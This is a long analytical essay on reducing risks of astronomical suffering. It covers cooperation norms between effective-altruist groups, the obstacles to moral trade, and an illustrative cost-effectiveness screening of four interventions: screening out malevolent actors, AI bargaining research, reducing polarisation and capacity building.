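In 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which advocated reducing suffering, tried to cooperate with longtermists who had other priorities. They agreed to write more considerately about the long-term future. EAF and the Foundational Research Institute, later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote guidelines for authors focused on suffering. Nick Beckstead, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, responded with separate guidelines for other longtermists.

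Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, asked authors to do four things:

- minimise the chance that readers come away contemplating causing extinction, mainly by writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks instead of how bad the future could be
- be charitable and balanced, and include some of the best arguments against their own position
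- promote cooperation and compromise
- put vivid descriptions of suffering in context.

Vollmer and colleagues worried about people who believe that the future will contain more bad than good, that they should maximise expected value by their own judgment even when most other people disagree, and that they should act on their ideas literally. Someone who believed all three might try something violent. EAF already argued against the second belief but could not stop everyone from adopting it, so it decided to do less to spread the first.

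In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked other longtermists to acknowledge that the future could contain terrible suffering even if humanity survives, and to state assumptions that people focused on suffering might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average. He also asked them to mention ways of preventing astronomical harm where this seemed helpful and the audience was receptive. Five organisations, including 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, endorsed the text, as did Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Carl Shulman.

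EAF hoped for regular research retreats with leading AI alignment researchers, better access to large donors and talented people, and advice from senior researchers. It also thought many of its recommendations were worth following even if nobody reciprocated, because they protected its reputation. EAF therefore gave up little by making these concessions, which made them good ones to offer. But other longtermists may have given something in return for restraint that EAF would have shown anyway.

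According to a reply in the discussion of *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, most of the people consulted were in favour, and EAF planned to reassess the guidelines at the end of the year. A commenter there thought the two sides dealt with each other's concerns differently, but that this might be fair. Authors focused on suffering had to include arguments against their own views, whereas Beckstead mainly asked other authors to state their assumptions and acknowledge bad futures.

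Knutsson, who had worked on s-risks at the Foundational Research Institute, criticized the guidelines much more harshly. He cited the two sets, together with a $1,000,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, as perhaps his most important example of troubling work behind the scenes, and accused those involved of censoring research and suppressing debate. He had some grounds for this, since both sets initially circulated in private and EAF encouraged authors to reconsider publishing some kinds of work or to share it only among researchers. But EAF also told authors to put honesty first if it conflicted with cooperation, and Beckstead said the same about truth.

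The promise of retreats and donors gave EAF a motive to accept limits on its writing. Research on s-risks depends on open argument about how bad the future might be, so such limits could have kept people from noticing mistakes on both sides. Rules about tone and context are much less likely to do this than advice to avoid a question altogether.

### Why moral trades fail

Trade is less common than its benefits would suggest. Tomasik asks why charities with opposite aims do not take some of the money they spend opposing each other and give it to a cause they share. One reason may be overconfidence. In his example of the ecologists and welfarists, each side should prefer a compromise worth 60 to a fight worth 50. But if each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, both will fight, although they cannot both be right. Some donors may also give to show their loyalty, and a deal with the other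 side would defeat that purpose.

Some value systems favor gambling for all resources over splitting them evenly. Suppose someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A brain made from half of all matter would then have only a quarter of the value of a brain made from all matter, while a 50% chance of making the larger brain would be worth half its value in expectation. Tomasik thinks agents with such values are rare, but one of them could be enough to start a conflict.

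Other people have sacred values, which they refuse to trade for money. Offering to pay for a concession can make them less willing to compromise. Tomasik reports that they are more open to giving up something sacred in return for something else sacred, so negotiators may do better by offering a moral concession of their own than by offering cash.

Trust is the main practical obstacle, according to Ord. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, which Ord calls factual trust. Receipts, occasional checks and deposits can help with that. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have stopped without the deal, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. No contract can enforce this, and Paul himself may not know what he would have done, especially several years ahead. Ord expects the problem to be smallest in deals of about a year between friends or people known to be honest.

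Moral trade can work among strangers. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let thousands of people arrange to swap votes across states. Someone in a safe state who preferred Al Gore could vote for Ralph Nader, while a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. A federal appeals court later ruled that such arrangements were legal if they were honest and no money changed hands. In 2012, a site called Repledge tried to cancel opposing donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

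Distance could make trade almost impossible after space settlement. Tomasik estimates that one round of negotiation across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, would take 110 million years, and nobody could easily check whether those living in distant galaxies were keeping their promises. He concludes that the easiest time to agree on how to use space is before settlement begins. The race to build AI leaves even less time, and the competitors lack the courts and contracts that make ordinary trade safe.

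A deal can benefit everyone who signs it and still be terrible for others. Tomasik accepts that stronger parties get more of what they want from bargains. Animals and artificial minds take no part in the bargaining, and the people who speak for them may trade away their interests.

### Objections to seeking common ground

*Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* (niplav, 2024) scores interventions for wild animals on popularity and effectiveness. If both scores follow a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, many options do well on both. But if both have fat tails, the best options on one score are far ahead of the rest and usually unremarkable on the other, so it is better to choose an option that is extreme on one score than a compromise.

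The same could be true of two moral views. Suppose two groups each fund one project, and a project's score on one view is independent of its score on the other. A project that just makes the top 0.1% on one view is then about as rare as one that just makes the top 3.2% on both. If scores are lognormal with σ = 2 and a median of 1, the specialised project scores 483 on one view and typically 1 on the other, while the compromise scores 41 on both. Each view therefore gets 484 units if each group funds its own favourite, but only 82 if both fund compromises. If scores are instead normal, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, compromises do slightly better, giving each view 27.4 units compared with 26.2 from separate favourites.

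This is a serious objection to projects designed to please everyone. It is weaker when the scores are related. They probably are for preventing wars between great powers, which are bad on almost every view. The objection also does not apply to trade, in which each group keeps its favourite project but drops the parts the other most dislikes, if doing so barely reduces the 484 units. Both sides then avoid a fight.

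For people who care only about reducing suffering, an intervention's popularity matters only because it changes how much suffering the intervention averts. Support from other value systems can bring in extra money, reduce opposition or make the result last longer. A project that would avert ten times as much suffering should not lose to a more popular one unless popularity makes up the difference. A commenter on *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* doubts more generally that anyone can choose between options scored on two measures without converting one score into the other.

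*Widely shared aims are less neglected.* If many groups support an intervention, some of them are probably already funding it, and estimates of neglectedness include their spending. Another commenter on the same post notes that others may already have taken the projects that do well on both scores.

People who want to reduce s-risks can influence existing work instead of adding to it. Suppose governments spend $200 million preparing rules for space. An adviser who persuades them to spend 1% of it on preventing cruelty by settlers redirects $2 million, which may be far more than the adviser costs. The people already doing that work have to be willing to listen, so good relations with them are especially valuable in a crowded field. In a small field that nobody else wants to enter, money is more useful than diplomacy.

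Vinding's warning against cooperating too much also applies to bargains, which can concede too much. Tomasik expects the movement against wild-animal suffering to grow, so he would not settle early for small concessions. He compares the choice to that of start-up founders who must decide whether to sell now or wait for a better offer that may never come.

Suppose a movement has 5% of the bargaining power today and will have 20% in thirty years. A permanent agreement now would secure 5% of what it wants, while waiting would secure 20%, or nothing if values or institutions become locked in before then. The movement should wait if the chance of such a lock-in is below 75%. It can avoid much of this dilemma by making temporary agreements that both sides renegotiate as their strength changes.

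Simple habits of cooperation have few of these risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes one rule for considering other value systems as easy to follow and unlikely to go wrong, although it is vague and captures far less than the maximum gains from trade. People can be polite, present opponents' views fairly and avoid needless harm to their projects without giving up a central aim. Cooperation that would require them to give one up deserves the same scrutiny as any other agreement that involves a substantial sacrifice.

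### Asking what each side would otherwise fund

Two groups may both approve of a project and still have no good reason to fund it together. Ord compares every trade with a default, which is what would happen without it. For a shared project, the default is whatever each group would do with the same money. People can check a proposal in three steps:

1. Write down what each group would fund if there were no agreement.
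2. Score those projects and the shared project on both views, including any harm that one group's project does by the other's standards.
3. Go ahead only if the shared project beats the combined defaults on each view.

Suppose one group wants to reduce s-risks and another wants to prevent extinction, and each has $1 million. Without an agreement, the first would fund research on bargaining between AI systems, which is worth 10 units by its own values and 1 by the other group's. The second would build disaster shelters, worth 10 units by its own values and −1 by the first group's. They are considering an agreement to both fund work to prevent war between great powers instead, where each million is worth 6 units by either group's values.

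| What the two groups fund | Value on the s-risk view | Value on the extinction view |
|---|---|---|
| AI bargaining research and shelters | 9 | 11 |
| Both fund war prevention | 12 | 12 |
| AI bargaining research and war prevention | 16 | 7 |

If the default is the first row, both groups gain from working together. But if the second group would fund war prevention anyway, as in the last row, the first group would lose 4 units by joining, because it would give up research that nobody else will fund. The second group would gain 5 units, so it would have an incentive to emphasize their common ground. It could still make the agreement worthwhile for both by giving up less than 5 units to provide something that the first group values at more than 4.

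The scores are guesses, but the defaults are partly on record, since budgets from previous years show what a group funds when nobody is bargaining with it. Asking about a group's plans before proposing a deal also helps, because a group that expects payment for dropping a project has a reason to claim it was about to start one. Opponents of space exploration, for example, should not pay a group to stop lobbying if it started lobbying only to be paid.

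Each group should also say which version of a project it would fund, because groups can agree on a project's name without agreeing on its content. Two groups may both support "AI governance" when one wants rules against threats between AI systems, the other wants limits on biological weapons, and neither would fund the other's version.

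## Screening four candidates from start to finish

This section screens four interventions from Baumann's 2021 overview: keeping malevolent people out of power, studying how AI systems bargain, reducing political polarisation and preparing later generations. Writers on s-risks have mostly assessed them qualitatively, so every estimate and worked example here is illustrative unless it comes with a source.

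Suppose that people can still influence 1,000 units of expected suffering, and count under importance only the part that a candidate could reach. The logarithmic formula then gives the suffering that an extra $1 million would avert, with two corrections:

- An intervention that backfires adds as much suffering as it would have averted. A 20% chance of backfire therefore leaves 80 − 20 = 60% of the value.
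- Work that pays off only after values or institutions lock in is worth nothing. The middle estimate puts the chance of lock-in at 2% a year, which gives even odds within about 34 years.

### Keeping malevolent people out of power

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) mainly proposes a test for sadism, psychopathy and other malevolent traits that a clever liar cannot cheat. Current tests mostly rely on interviews and questionnaires. Psychologists also learn most about psychopaths from prisoners, who tend to be impulsive, but the most dangerous people are probably cruel, self-controlled and never caught.

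Researchers could ask former colleagues to rate a person, or use brain scans to check whether the person takes pleasure in seeing pain. Parties, boards and governments would then screen candidates for the most powerful posts, much as governments vet people for top-secret clearance. Althaus and Baumann also suggest screening the people whose feedback trains advanced AI.

A sadistic ruler with advanced AI could create suffering on purpose, and nobody could stop it if the ruler's power were permanent. Malevolent people are probably more willing to make threats and ignore warning signs in an AI project. The historical evidence for this risk is suggestive but weak. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all fit the description of a malevolent leader, but Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. Political instability and extremist ideology may also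 explain more of that harm than personality does.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) raises a further doubt about how much screening could achieve. It describes a survey of 1,084 people about eternal punishment. Between 11% and 14% of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that people should create hell if it does not exist, chose "forever" as the time evil people should spend in unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. The figure was 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

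Online surveys about strange hypotheticals are unreliable, and most of these people might not act on their answers. But wanting hell to exist correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25), so a test for sadism would miss many people who might support extreme cruelty out of conviction.

Even an accurate test would make many mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and the test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 9 malevolent people and about 50 others, so only about 15% of the flagged candidates would be malevolent. A board could investigate flagged candidates further, but rejecting someone because of the test result alone would be unfair.

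Althaus and Baumann give several reasons why few people have tried to develop such tests. The research is difficult, and one brain scanner costs $0.3 million to $3 million. Ruthless people can also be useful to companies and political parties, and most people probably overestimate their ability to spot them. This overconfidence suggests that good opportunities remain, but the difficulty of the research makes the work less tractable.

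80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* rates the problem "Sometimes recommended". It says work on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but 80,000 Hours knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priorities.

Misuse is the most likely way this could backfire, since a government could declare its opponents psychopaths. Buhler (2025), in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, also describes a "saliency hazard". Hardly anyone would create astronomical suffering for its own sake, so publicising the possibility might give the idea to someone who would never have had it. He also warns that if sadistic rulers tend to destroy their rivals, reducing sadism could increase s-risks by leaving a larger number of powerful groups that can fight each other. This effect is speculative, but the saliency hazard is a good reason to write about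 detection and safeguards and leave out detailed scenarios.

Opposition would probably come from leaders who fear the results and from people who object to judging anyone by innate traits. *What is malevolence?* points out that stigma makes it hard for people to think objectively about dark traits or acknowledge them. Althaus and Baumann argue that people with almost any values have reason to support the aim itself, because hardly anyone wants a sadist in charge of advanced technology.

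### Research on bargaining and surrogate goals

Two AI systems can fail to reach agreement even if both want to avoid a fight. Suppose they must divide 100 units of a resource. One considers an equal split fair, while the other thinks it deserves 70 units because it contributed more. Together they demand 120 units. If neither gives way, they fight, destroy 60 units and expect to keep 20 each.

They could instead agree in advance to toss a coin between the two proposals. The first system would then expect 40 units and the second 60, so both would do better than if they fought. DiGiovanni describes research on bargaining methods of this kind, which AI systems with different but reasonable ideas of fairness would have an incentive to adopt. Other researchers study how systems could reveal information to each other, because systems that are unsure of a rival's strength or intentions may risk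 a conflict.

DiGiovanni also describes *safe Pareto improvements*. These are ways of delegating a decision, for example to an AI system, so that every party prefers the result to what would otherwise have happened. Surrogate goals are one way to achieve this.

Suppose an extortionist threatens to poison a city's reservoir unless the AI system that runs it pays him $1 million. The system pays 60% of the time. When it refuses, he carries out the threat and causes 100 units of suffering, so the expected harm is 40 units.

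The city then trains the system to care about a worthless glass ball exactly as much as it cares about the water. The extortionist now prefers to threaten the ball, because he gets his money just as often and smashing glass is cheaper and less risky than poisoning a reservoir. When the system refuses to pay, he breaks the ball and nobody suffers.

The details have to be right:

- If the system pays only 30% of the time to save the ball, the extortionist will go back to threatening the water.
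- If it pays 90% of the time, the city loses more money than before.
- The extortionist has to believe that the system really cares about the ball.
- Cheap threats may attract more extortionists. Nobody would be poisoned, but the city would pay more often.

A surrogate goal also gives no protection against a sadist, who wants people to suffer and has no interest in a glass ball. Bargaining research therefore cannot replace safeguards against malevolent people.

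*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* summarises Taylor's 2025 list of properties that could lead powerful agents, including AI systems, to cause s-risks. They include spite, vengefulness, risk-seeking, a tendency to escalate conflicts and little skill at calming them. Developers could test systems for these properties before release, which is easier than predicting a particular war. Buhler cautions that some spite may be useful because it deters bullies, so removing all of it could leave a system open to exploitation.

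The importance of this work is very uncertain. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers it plausible that intentional harm, including harm from conflicts and threats, accounts for most expected future suffering. Baumann calls threats one of the most plausible ways the worst outcomes could arise, but considers research on preventing them somewhat more speculative than work on values or politics. Such research could also prevent only part of the harm from conflict, so the table gives a range of 50 to 450 units.

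Tractability depends heavily on whether AI developers use the results. DiGiovanni notes that companies in a race have little incentive to adopt safeguards against unlikely disasters, because such safeguards don't improve a system's everyday work. Few people have a reason to oppose the research, and anyone who stands to lose from a war between AI systems can support it, whatever else they value. But developers may resist anything that delays a release. The most likely backfire is that better knowledge of bargaining would also help people or AI systems make more effective threats.

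### Reducing political polarisation

Voting reform is the most concrete proposal for reducing polarisation. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the political scientist Lee Drutman, who blames much of the polarisation in the United States on the rigid two-party system that its electoral rules produce. He favours proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, and fusion voting, which lets several parties nominate the same candidate. The argument for proportional representation is that parties needing coalition partners have less reason to call all their rivals evil.

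Polarisation could lead to s-risks by bringing fanatical or malevolent leaders to power. Extremists on each side confirm the other side's fears, and moderates come under pressure to choose between them. In Germany, the Communists and Nazis together won 13% of the vote in 1928 and 56% in 1933. Germany already had proportional representation in those years, so the reform can fail to prevent a spiral of hatred.

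Polarisation may be about as important as malevolence, but it is much less neglected. Althaus and Baumann call work to promote democracy and political stability "rather crowded". The table therefore uses an assumed equivalent of $200 million for existing work, after a discount for work that does little to prevent s-risks. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* similarly concludes that none of the political interventions it covers scores exceptionally well on importance, tractability and neglectedness. It adds that small improvements in how people spend the enormous sums in this area could still be valuable.

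Voting reform is most likely to backfire by giving extremist parties seats that the old rules denied them. A campaign that one side sees as a trick to win elections could also increase the hostility it was meant to reduce. The most likely opponents are politicians who owe their seats to the current rules. People with almost any values can support less hatred and better compromises, but they may disagree once they have to choose a particular voting system.

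### Building the capacity of future people

To prepare later generations, DiGiovanni recommends writing detailed guides to the risk factors and learning about fields such as history, economics, game theory and machine learning. He also recommends spreading norms, such as cooperation, that will help the work continue. These steps would reduce s-risks indirectly, by passing knowledge and contacts to successors who recognise a danger in time and have enough influence to prevent it.

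People may lose interest long before then. Ajantaival pointed out in 2025 that someone can do this work well and still have no visible results, because success means that something does not happen. He suggests that people who work on s-risks develop a wide range of personal strengths and habits, since neglecting a few important ones can undermine the rest. The advice is sensible, but he gives no evidence that people who follow it stay in the field longer.

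Capacity building scores high on importance because it could help against nearly any s-risk, including ones nobody has thought of. Its tractability is lower because every step has to work. Few organisations do it specifically to reduce s-risks, so the table lists an assumed budget of $5 million.

Expanding the movement to reduce suffering can backfire if it grows faster than its members' judgement and some of them act on crude plans. Most people have no reason to oppose a small research community, but that could change if the public associated it with a wish for human extinction. The strongest support will come from people with suffering-focused views. Others can favour better knowledge and more cooperation without wanting a larger movement.

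### The comparison table

The ranges below are illustrative, with the middle estimates in brackets.

| Test | Malevolent actors | Bargaining research | Polarisation | Capacity building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, out of 1,000 units | 50–200 (100) | 50–450 (150) | 50–200 (100) | 100–600 (300) |
| Share solved by a doubling | 1–4% (2%) | 0.2–5% (2%) | 1–4% (2%) | 0.5–2% (1%) |
| Current resources | $5–20 million (10) | $5–20 million (10) | $100–400 million (200) | $2–10 million (5) |
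| Chance of backfire | 10–40% (20%) | 5–25% (10%) | 5–30% (15%) | 10–40% (20%) |
| Years until the work pays off | 15 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Likeliest backfire | Governments brand opponents as psychopaths | Better methods of making threats | Extremists gain seats, or reform becomes a partisan fight | New members act on crude plans |
| Likeliest opponents | Leaders who fear the tests, critics of discrimination | Developers who want no delay | Politicians who benefit from current rules | Critics who link the movement with extinction |
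| Supporting value systems | Almost all | Almost all that lose from conflict | Almost all, until they discuss details | Mainly suffering-focused views |
| Suffering averted by an extra $1 million | 0.12 units | 0.27 units | 0.007 units | 0.32 units |

For malevolent actors, the formula gives 100 × 0.02 × log₂(1.1) = 0.275 units. The 20% chance of backfire reduces this to 0.165. The chance that lock-in has not happened after 15 years is 0.98¹⁵, or 74%, which leaves 0.12 units.

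Capacity building's lead over bargaining research is too small to be meaningful, because its estimate is so uncertain. An extra $1 million for capacity building would avert 0.009 units if every input with a range took its worst value, and about 3.7 if every one took its best. Work on polarisation is much further behind, mainly because of the money other people already spend on it.

The four results should not be added together, because that would count some of the same suffering twice. Part of what capacity building achieves would come from successors who work on bargaining or malevolence.

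### Changing one input at a time

| Change | Malevolent actors | Bargaining research | Polarisation | Capacity building | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimates | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.32 | Capacity building |
| Chance of lock-in rises to 10% a year | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.06 | Bargaining research |
| Capacity building has a 40% chance of backfire | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.11 | Bargaining research |
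| A doubling solves only 0.2% of bargaining failures | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.32 | Capacity building |
| Bargaining research could reach 450 units | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.007 | 0.32 | Bargaining research |
| Malevolence accounts for 200 units | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.32 | Capacity building |
| Polarisation accounts for 200 units | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.015 | 0.32 | Capacity building |

The date of lock-in matters most for candidates that take a long time to produce results. If the chance of lock-in is 10% a year, it is as likely as not to happen within about seven years, and capacity building loses more than four fifths of its value. Bargaining research ranks above capacity building once the chance exceeds about 3.5% a year. On these figures, bargaining research is therefore the better choice for anyone who expects powerful AI to settle the future within two decades.

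A small change in the chance of backfire has the same effect. Capacity building falls behind bargaining research if its chance of backfire is above 24%, only four percentage points higher than the middle estimate. Nobody can estimate this chance to within four points, so a donor who prefers capacity building needs a reason to trust the particular people who would receive the money.

Bargaining research drops to third place if developers mostly ignore it. Before funding more theory, a donor could ask engineers at AI companies whether they would use the results and what they would have to give up to do so.

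Work on malevolence stays third if any one of its own inputs changes within its range. Polarisation stays last if any single input changes within its range. This result depends on how much of the existing work is counted. Someone who thinks nearly all of it is useless for preventing s-risks would use a figure much smaller than $200 million and could reach a different ranking.

### Which versions fail and which a redesign could rescue

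None of the four candidates fails a test in every version, though some versions should be ruled out. Polarisation scores low because so many people already work on it, but that doesn't rule it out.

Promoting genetic selection against malevolent traits fails the tests for backfire and backlash. Althaus and Baumann do not advocate genetic enhancement, but they argue that if people adopt it anyway, it would be important to select against extreme malevolence, for instance by avoiding embryos that score above the 99th percentile for dark traits. They also warn that even discussing selection for personality could inspire misuse, and that a regime might breed out rebelliousness by calling it antisocial. Given the atrocities people have committed in the name of improving humans, a campaign for such selection could also discredit other safeguards against malevolence.

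Compulsory tests run by governments fail too, at least where no independent court can overturn a false result. Tests that companies adopt voluntarily for a few powerful posts are much safer if outsiders run them and candidates can appeal.

Another way to make work on malevolence worthwhile is to start inside AI companies. DiGiovanni recommends better security against hackers and stronger checks on who controls a company's systems, while *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* stresses preventing AI-enabled coups. Suppose such measures produce benefits in three years instead of 15 and have a 10% chance of backfiring. An extra $1 million would then avert 0.21 units. If the chance of lock-in is 10% a year, it would avert 0.16 units, more than any of the original candidates would.

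The gain disappears if others are already doing the same work. With $40 million in existing resources instead of $10 million, the figure falls from 0.21 to 0.05. Companies will pay to keep hackers out for their own reasons, but executives have little reason to fund checks on themselves, so donors should concentrate on those checks.

For polarisation, the best redesign is to improve existing work instead of adding to it. If a $1 million study made the $200 million of existing work 5% more effective, it would do as much good as another $10 million of such work and avert about 0.07 units, ten times as much as an ordinary grant of the same size. The study would have to test which programmes reduce hostility on both sides, and the organisations running them would have to act on the results.

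Researchers should test surrogate goals on weaker AI systems before putting them in powerful ones. A system that cares too little about the surrogate, or cares about the wrong thing, could leave people as exposed to threats as before while its owners believe they are safe. Researchers could start with software agents that negotiate over small sums, and check whether threats target the surrogate instead and whether the agents behave normally when nobody threatens them.

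Briefing people who already work at AI companies or in government can build capacity faster than training students who may have influence in 20 years. Suppose the briefings pay off in five years but reach only half as many units of suffering. With the middle estimate of the chance of lock-in, they would avert 0.21 units, less than the training would. If the chance of lock-in is 10% a year, they would avert 0.14 units, compared with 0.06 for the training. A donor who is unsure when lock-in will happen could fund some of each.
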